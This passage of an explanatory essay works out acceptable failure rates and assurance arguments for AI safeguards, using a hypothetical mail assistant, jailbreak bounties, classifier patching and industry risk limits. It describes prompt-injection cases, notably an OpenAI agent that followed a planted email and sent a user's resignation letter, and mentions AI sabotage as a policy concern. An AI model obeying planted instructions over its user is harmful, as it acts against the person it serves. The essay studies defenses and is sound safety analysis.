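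The argument also needs a source for the probability of each claim. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of experts in a Delphi process, a structured procedure for pooling experts' estimates. Other teams could rerun the process and get similar answers, but those answers could still be wrong. The process may be more useful for deciding which doubts to work on. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how likely they are to be justified, how much they would damage the argument and how much effort they would take to resolve.

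### Resting the claim on a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer that critical claims about an AI system not depend on a learned component. In their view, engineers can have high confidence only in components whose behavior they understand almost completely, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. They therefore want critical properties to depend as far as possible on guards. Guards are simpler components that keep the system safe whatever the learned part does, and some of them are built and checked by conventional methods.

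The rule that the mail assistant may write only to people in the company directory is such a guard. To argue that the merger draft will not leave the company by email, the owner needs the rule's code, a review of that code and evidence that every outgoing message passes through the rule. The owner does not need to estimate the attacker's skill or patience. The argument can still fail if the draft has another way out, as with EchoLeak, but a reviewer can look for overlooked routes one by one.

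A conventional guard often cannot check for misuse of a general-purpose model, because the harm lies in what an answer means. The same paragraph about purifying a chemical could help a student, a pesticide maker or an attacker. Ordinary code cannot reliably separate dangerous explanations from harmless ones in every wording and language, so another learned component or people must do it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a similar limit for self-driving cars, where a guard often needs machine learning to perceive what is on the road.

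Conventional guards can still control who uses the model and how much. The hypothetical developer's identity checks do this, as does Anthropic's vetting of users before it exempts them from the classifiers. These guards also need assurance. Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000 contractors, and Anthropic found that many of the vendors could not have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

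A defense can also act later on the path to harm. In the uplift model, hardening critical infrastructure against hackers would reduce *D*, the damage per success, or the chance of success. An owner can count that reduction without knowing anything about the classifiers, as long as the attackers do not choose another target.

### Keeping the claim true after release

The forecast covers only the next month, so somebody has to keep renewing it. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to spend months at a time looking for jailbreaks, and to follow social media and black markets as real attackers would. A bounty program can do part of this work. Anthropic first offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The top reward came to $520 an hour for about 50 hours of skilled work. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000, and on average more than 100 people took part each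 month.

A novice with less than $30,000 cannot outbid the top reward, but a seller can offer the same jailbreak to several buyers. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to watch black markets, and in 2025 it planned to reconsider the rewards if jailbreaks were worth more there. A month without reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that participants have lost interest, so the number of active testers matters as much as the number of jailbreaks they find. The program also covers only answers to eight biological questions.

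Incident counts have two further weaknesses. First, a jailbreak that produces one rude sentence and one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help would each count as one incident. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks because developers and governments have not agreed on one. Second, a count includes only recorded incidents, so the 133 million unlogged exchanges added nothing to it. In 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers scan past exchanges for jailbreaks, as a possible way to measure how often people discover them. It has since given this monitoring less priority because it did not find the results actionable enough.

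Patch times determine how long each discovered attack remains useful. Anthropic tested its patching procedure on about 16,000 red-team prompts sorted by date. It trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one or two hours, but deploying the classifier could take days. The patch also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Fixing a more basic weakness could take weeks or months.

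The share of days on which a working jailbreak is available is roughly the number of new jailbreaks per day times the number of days each stays open. If each stays open for five days, the developer can keep that share to one day in ten only if new ones appear no more than once every 50 days. The days open must be counted from when attackers can first use the jailbreak, not from when the developer hears of it. Other kinds of unauthorized access can also go unnoticed for a long time. When a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unauthorized access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

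Finally, the case needs to state the conditions under which the claim will be withdrawn. Clymer and colleagues withdraw it when the forecast exceeds the limit. Anthropic's 2025 report lists changes to watch for, such as new evidence about how much access attackers need, or more public jailbreaks than expected. In it, Anthropic promises corrective action within 30 days of learning of a serious change. The report sets no numerical threshold for how frequent jailbreaks can be, and it offers the possible responses as examples, not commitments.

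The owner of the mail assistant could be more specific. The thresholds below are invented.

| Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, the classifier or the tools | The claim lapses until the red team has tested the new version |
| Anyone finds a text that works more than one time in 1,000 | The assistant sends nothing without approval until a patch has passed its tests |
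| Test emails show that some mail bypasses the classifier | The assistant stops reading mail from that route |
| Blocking a new attack takes more than a day from its first delivery | The owner recalculates the expected harm with the longer delay |
| Fewer than ten outside testers were active in the past month | The owner hires a red team before renewing the claim |

The owner should settle these thresholds before release. Afterward, withdrawing the claim means taking a feature away from 100,000 users, so the owner will be tempted to accept a text that works one time in 900 as close enough.

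## Setting an acceptable failure rate

An assurance case is an argument that expected harm will stay below a limit, and someone has to choose that limit. The system's owner can start, before any attack, by deciding how many losses are tolerable.

### Working backward from harm

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *r*, and a share *q* of the successes leads to an actual loss. The expected number of losses is *N* × *r* × *q*. If the owner will accept *L* losses a year, the failure rate must satisfy

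*r* ≤ *L* / (*N* × *q*).

The mail assistant has 100,000 users. If each receives five hostile messages a year, *N* is 500,000. If the owner tolerates one theft a year and every successful injection leads to a theft, the failure rate can be at most two in a million.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 500,000 attempts takes about 1.5 million independent attempts without a success. The public challenge that Willison described had 6,000 attempts, which is 250 times fewer. At the challenge's cost per attempt, 1.5 million attempts would cost $125,000.

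The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's extra safeguards, compared with a 3.7 percent success rate without them. If each scenario is one independent attempt, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 percent, more than 10,000 times the target. The true rate may be far lower, and most of the 500,000 messages would be cruder than the test attacks. But the owner can't tell from this test whether the assistant meets the limit.

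The requirement is much easier to meet if a successful injection rarely leads to a loss. Suppose ordinary code limits what the assistant can do, so that only one successful injection in a thousand ends in a theft. The tolerable failure rate then rises to two in a thousand, which takes only 1,500 injection attempts, all unsuccessful, to show.

| Hostile messages per year | Breaches that cause a theft | Tolerable failure rate | Clean attempts needed |
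|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | All | 2 in a million | 1.5 million |
| 5 million | All | 2 in 10 million | 15 million |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1,500 |

The owner then needs evidence for the figure of one in a thousand as well. A red team could skip the injection, take direct control of the model's tool calls and try to get data out. If 3,000 independent tries all failed, the rule of three would bound *q* at one in a thousand. The two tests together need 4,500 attempts instead of 1.5 million. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%.)

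This saving depends on *q* staying the same, and attackers will try to raise it. Once somebody finds a route that the code doesn't cover, as happened with EchoLeak, nearly every breach can cause a loss. A review of every route by which data can leave is therefore better evidence for an estimate of *q* than a sample of attempts.

An owner who accepts an average of one theft a year should expect at least one theft in about 63 percent of years, if thefts are independent. A 95 percent chance of a theft-free year requires a failure rate of about one in ten million. Showing that the defense meets that rate takes some 30 million attempts without a failure.

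### Attackers who respond to the odds

A safety engineer can usually treat *N* as given, because the number of storms an aircraft meets doesn't depend on how well it withstands them. Attackers decide how often to try, and one who wants money will continue as long as it pays. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *G*, an attack is profitable when *r* × *G* is greater than *c*. The defense therefore makes attacks unprofitable if

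*r* < *c* / *G*.

If a message costs a tenth of a cent and a stolen account brings in $500, the break-even rate is again two in a million. At that rate, 500,000 messages cost $500 and lead to one theft worth $500. The two calculations agree only because of the figures chosen here.

Suppose the failure rate is one in 100,000 instead. The same messages cost $500 but bring in $2,500, so attackers have a reason to send more. If they send ten times as many, the owner can expect 50 thefts a year rather than the five calculated from last year's message count. An owner who calculates a tolerable rate from past attempts should check whether attacks would be profitable at that rate, because if so, the number of attempts is likely to grow.

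The owner can also deter attackers by raising *c* or lowering *G*. If sending a message to the assistant costs a cent, for instance because senders need a verified domain, the break-even rate rises to two in 100,000. If a bank delays unusual transfers long enough to cancel fraudulent ones, a stolen account is worth less to an attacker.

For the persistent attacker, the calculation covers a whole campaign. If the 200 emails cost $4,000 in skilled work and the merger draft is worth $1 million, the campaign is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 0.4 percent. That is about two in 100,000 per email, ten times the mass mailer's break-even rate, because each email costs 20,000 times as much while the draft is worth only 2,000 times as much as an account.

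Deterrence has several weaknesses as a basis for a limit. A government that wants the draft for intelligence, or a vandal who wants attention, may not care whether an attack makes money. Attackers also act on what they believe about the odds, so a beginner who overestimates the chance of success may lose money overall and still rob someone. The mass mailer's two days of preparation add to the cost of an attack, but the owner can't count on that cost as a deterrent because the same text might also work against other companies' assistants.

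The attacker's gain can be much smaller than the victim's loss. If a theft brings the thief $500 but costs the user $5,000, a defense that makes attacks unprofitable could still leave users with larger losses than the owner accepts. The owner can calculate the highest failure rate that keeps attacks unprofitable and the highest that keeps users' losses acceptable, then use the lower of the two.

### Limits from other industries

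Regulators of dangerous industries have used numerical limits for decades. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples to see what AI developers could learn from them.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
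| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few have set their own by systematically comparing costs and benefits.

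Aviation's failure limit would make little sense for the mail assistant. At one failure per billion hostile messages, the owner could expect one theft in 2,000 years, and demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion attempts without a failure. Few people would pay for that to prevent a $5,000 loss. The aviation limit suits an event that can kill everyone on board, and it is set per hour because risk in the air accumulates with time. A script can make thousands of attempts in an hour, so the limit for a system under attack has to be set per attempt or per campaign.

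Publishing an aircraft part's limit doesn't make the part fail more often. In security, however, an attacker who finds one weakness can use it again the same day against every customer. A failure rate measured over years of operation can therefore become useless within a day, even if the system hasn't changed.

The care regulators take in defining what a limit covers carries over better. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three together, which left the total about the same. The owner of the mail assistant could mistakenly accept ten thefts a year by setting a limit of one a year for each of ten kinds of attack.

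An acceptable risk may still be worth reducing. British law has long required employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Many industries combine this with two limits. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and nobody has to reduce a risk that is already below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

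Suppose the mail assistant falls between the two limits, with four expected thefts a year that cost users $20,000 in total. A new filter would prevent two of them and cost $20,000 a year to run. It would save users only $10,000, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the owner would have to buy it unless a cost of twice the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague and say it leads to excessive caution. The rule still suits a learned defense because it requires the owner to adopt cheap improvements as they appear, even after a test meets the target.

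### The dispute over 99 percent

Willison (2025) often hears the argument that a defense against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99 percent of the time, since no security fix is guaranteed. Willison disagrees, because parameterized queries stop SQL injection completely. If a programmer uses them incorrectly and someone reports the mistake, correcting it restores full protection. Willison argues that if defenses against SQL injection were only 99 percent effective, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe. Willison also gives a failing grade to products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks.

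If 99 percent of 500,000 hostile messages to the mail assistant fail, the other 5,000 succeed. If each success leads to a theft, the number of thefts is 5,000 times the owner's limit. A message that costs a tenth of a cent would bring in $5 on average, so attackers would send many more.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company defends an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims instead to reduce the risk and make attacks increasingly difficult. To do this, OpenAI trains an automated attacker, uses the successful attacks to retrain the agent and improve the other safeguards, then releases the update.

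OpenAI's automated attacker found an attack in which a planted email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI describes how it responds to such discoveries but does not say what failure rate would be acceptable.

The two positions are closer than they seem when an owner can contain a breach. A defense that fails 1 percent of the time would meet the limit of one theft a year if no more than one breach in 5,000 led to a theft. A learned filter cannot achieve that alone, but code that removes a capability the thief needs might. Willison (2025) proposes this remedy in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

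They differ more over agents that need broad access to be useful. By Willison's standard, an agent that reads untrusted pages, has access to private accounts and can send messages to outsiders has no reliable protection against data theft, however often the developer retrains it. OpenAI offers such an agent and treats the remaining risk as something to manage. The comparison with SQL injection shows why a complete fix would be better, but not how to build one for current models. An owner who accepts Willison's standard therefore has to restrict the agent or do without it.

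Containment has limits. A rule allowing the agent to email only colleagues would not have stopped the resignation letter. Unless the user must approve every email, protection depends on how often the model follows planted instructions, and the owner has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

### How far to trust the calculation

The backward calculation requires the number of attempts and the share of breaches that cause a loss, and the deterrence calculation requires the attacker's costs and gains. Owners usually have to guess most of these figures. Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security in numbers, including methods borrowed from economics and reliability theory. It found that the validity of most methods remained "strikingly unclear" and that it was uncertain what valid results existed for systems in operation.

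The survey predates the large attack tests on language models. Those tests have improved the evidence about *r*, at least for the attackers who took part, but not about the number of attempts or the harm from each breach. A precise failure rate does not help much if the estimated number of attacks could be off by a factor of ten.

An owner can at least check the forecast against experience. If thefts are independent and the expected number is one a year, only about 2 percent of years will have four or more. Four reported thefts in a year would therefore strongly suggest that some assumption was wrong. A year with no reported thefts would be weak evidence that the forecast was right, because 37 percent of years should have none and users may not notice every theft.

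Because of the same uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues give numerical limits a supporting role. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

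Risk thresholds concern what people actually want to avoid, but risk estimates are unreliable. Capabilities are easier to test, but a dangerous capability need not cause much harm if few people would misuse it or other defenses are strong. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company proceed in this order:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the steps by which a model could contribute to the harm.
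3. Use this map to estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for decisions about development and release.

In their view, the risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them. If a company's risk estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or run further tests rather than stop automatically.

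Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors judge separate steps on the path to harm. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because most people who bear the risk have no say in a company's decisions.

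The owner of the mail assistant could use the same approach. The owner would use the limit of one theft a year to work out which actions the code must block and what the red team must fail to do. Each release would have to meet those requirements, and the owner would recalculate them when the estimates of attackers or losses changed.

### What the EU and AI companies require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to the most advanced models. The code is a voluntary way for providers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may do this in numbers, such as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

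Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and justify how using them keeps risk acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainties, including the chance that attackers get around safeguards. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. These measures set no maximum for the probability of harm or the success rate of jailbreaks.

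CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must fix it in advance, so they cannot raise it shortly before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the chapter as an improvement on the usual practice of comparing capabilities with thresholds without estimating the risk. But one company's limit could be a thousand times higher than another's, and both companies would still be following the procedure.

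The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July likewise relies on argument instead of a number. For models that could help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not define "significantly." Anthropic expects to meet this standard but makes no guarantees, because attackers keep adapting.

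Anthropic commits to making its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A red team can test this by running the same attacks on both systems, without estimating how many terrorists there are or how long they persist. Passing this test would not show that the first classifiers were good enough. The policy does set a numerical threshold for one capability, automated research, which is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

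The written commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Its reports now also consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The acceptable risk from the same model could therefore depend on what competitors do.

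Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also emphasizes flexibility, outlining processes that can incorporate better evaluation and risk-management techniques as they develop.

A developer can publish a number and still leave the acceptable risk undefined. xAI (2025) said its August 2025 framework set quantitative thresholds. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary, quotes two of them, which were that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The commentary calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them provides little evidence of safety.

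xAI did not specify whether the limit of one in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. If it applied only without them, a model could meet the limit and still answer everything after a well-known jailbreak. Even without a jailbreak, if the failures are random, someone who asks a question 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. In June, xAI (2026) published a newer framework that treats vulnerability to jailbreaks as one form of "abuse potential", alongside undesirable tendencies such as deception and dual-use capabilities such as hacking.

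### The cost of a stricter limit

Lowering a defense's failure rate usually does some harm, much of it to honest users. The mail assistant scans about 1.8 billion emails a year. Suppose a stricter filter would reduce the expected number of thefts from two a year to one, but wrongly block one more genuine email in every 100,000. Users would lose another 18,000 emails a year. If each lost email does $1 of harm, the stricter filter does $18,000 of harm a year to prevent one $5,000 theft.

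The result reverses if an attacker could steal the merger draft, which would cost $1 million. A single setting for all mail is therefore wasteful. The owner could use the strict filter only when the assistant has access to especially sensitive files, and accept more false alarms in those cases.

Koessler and colleagues describe the same choice for advanced AI. The more someone worries about harm relative to losing a model's benefits, the stricter the limit they will set. A false alarm from a classifier that guards against biological weapons may stop a vaccine researcher. It is easy to count refused questions but much harder to value the research that did not happen. The people who lose a useful answer are often not the people a successful attack would hurt, so adding up both harms does not settle who should bear them.

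### Harm that no average describes

An annual average works best for losses that people can repair. For example, a user can change a stolen password, and the owner can block the text used to steal it before an attacker uses it again. For an irreversible loss, such as the publication of a secret merger draft, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the annual rate. If the annual chance stays at 1 percent, the chance over 30 years is about 26 percent.

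Anthropic's policy separately recommends that developers argue that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Such sabotage might do no visible damage at first, so a count of past incidents could look reassuring until it was too late to act.

An average also doesn't show how large a single loss can be. Suppose the 500,000 hostile messages come from five equal mass mailings a year, and each mailing's text works either on everyone who receives it or on no one. If the average is still one theft a year, nearly every year will have none, but about once in 100,000 years there will be 100,000 thefts, costing $500 million. An owner who saved $5,000 a year to cover the average loss could not pay for them.

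Past losses may not reveal the average in such cases. Suppose every incident costs at least $1,000, and the chance that it costs more than *x* dollars is 1,000/*x*. A loss ten times as large is then a tenth as likely, so every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average. The average is about $7,900 if the largest possible loss is $1 million, and about $14,800 if it is $1 billion. A record of 100 incidents would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a loss above $1 million, so it could not show which average is right.

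Many regulators set separate limits for accidents of different sizes. They can plot the highest acceptable frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, and require accidents that kill 100 times as many people to be more than 100 times as rare. This reflects a judgment, which calculating expected losses cannot provide, that one disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths.

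The mail assistant's owner could accept an average of one theft a year and also require that the chance of more than 1,000 thefts in a year be at most one in 10,000. Testing could hardly show that the assistant meets the second limit, because that depends on whether someone will find a text that works on nearly every user's assistant. The owner could instead limit the damage with ordinary code. For example, once the assistants of 20 different users have written to the same new outside address, the code could block that address until a person has checked it. An attacker would then get at most 20 thefts from each address. The attacker could register more addresses, but each would add to the cost of the attack and give the owner another chance to notice it.
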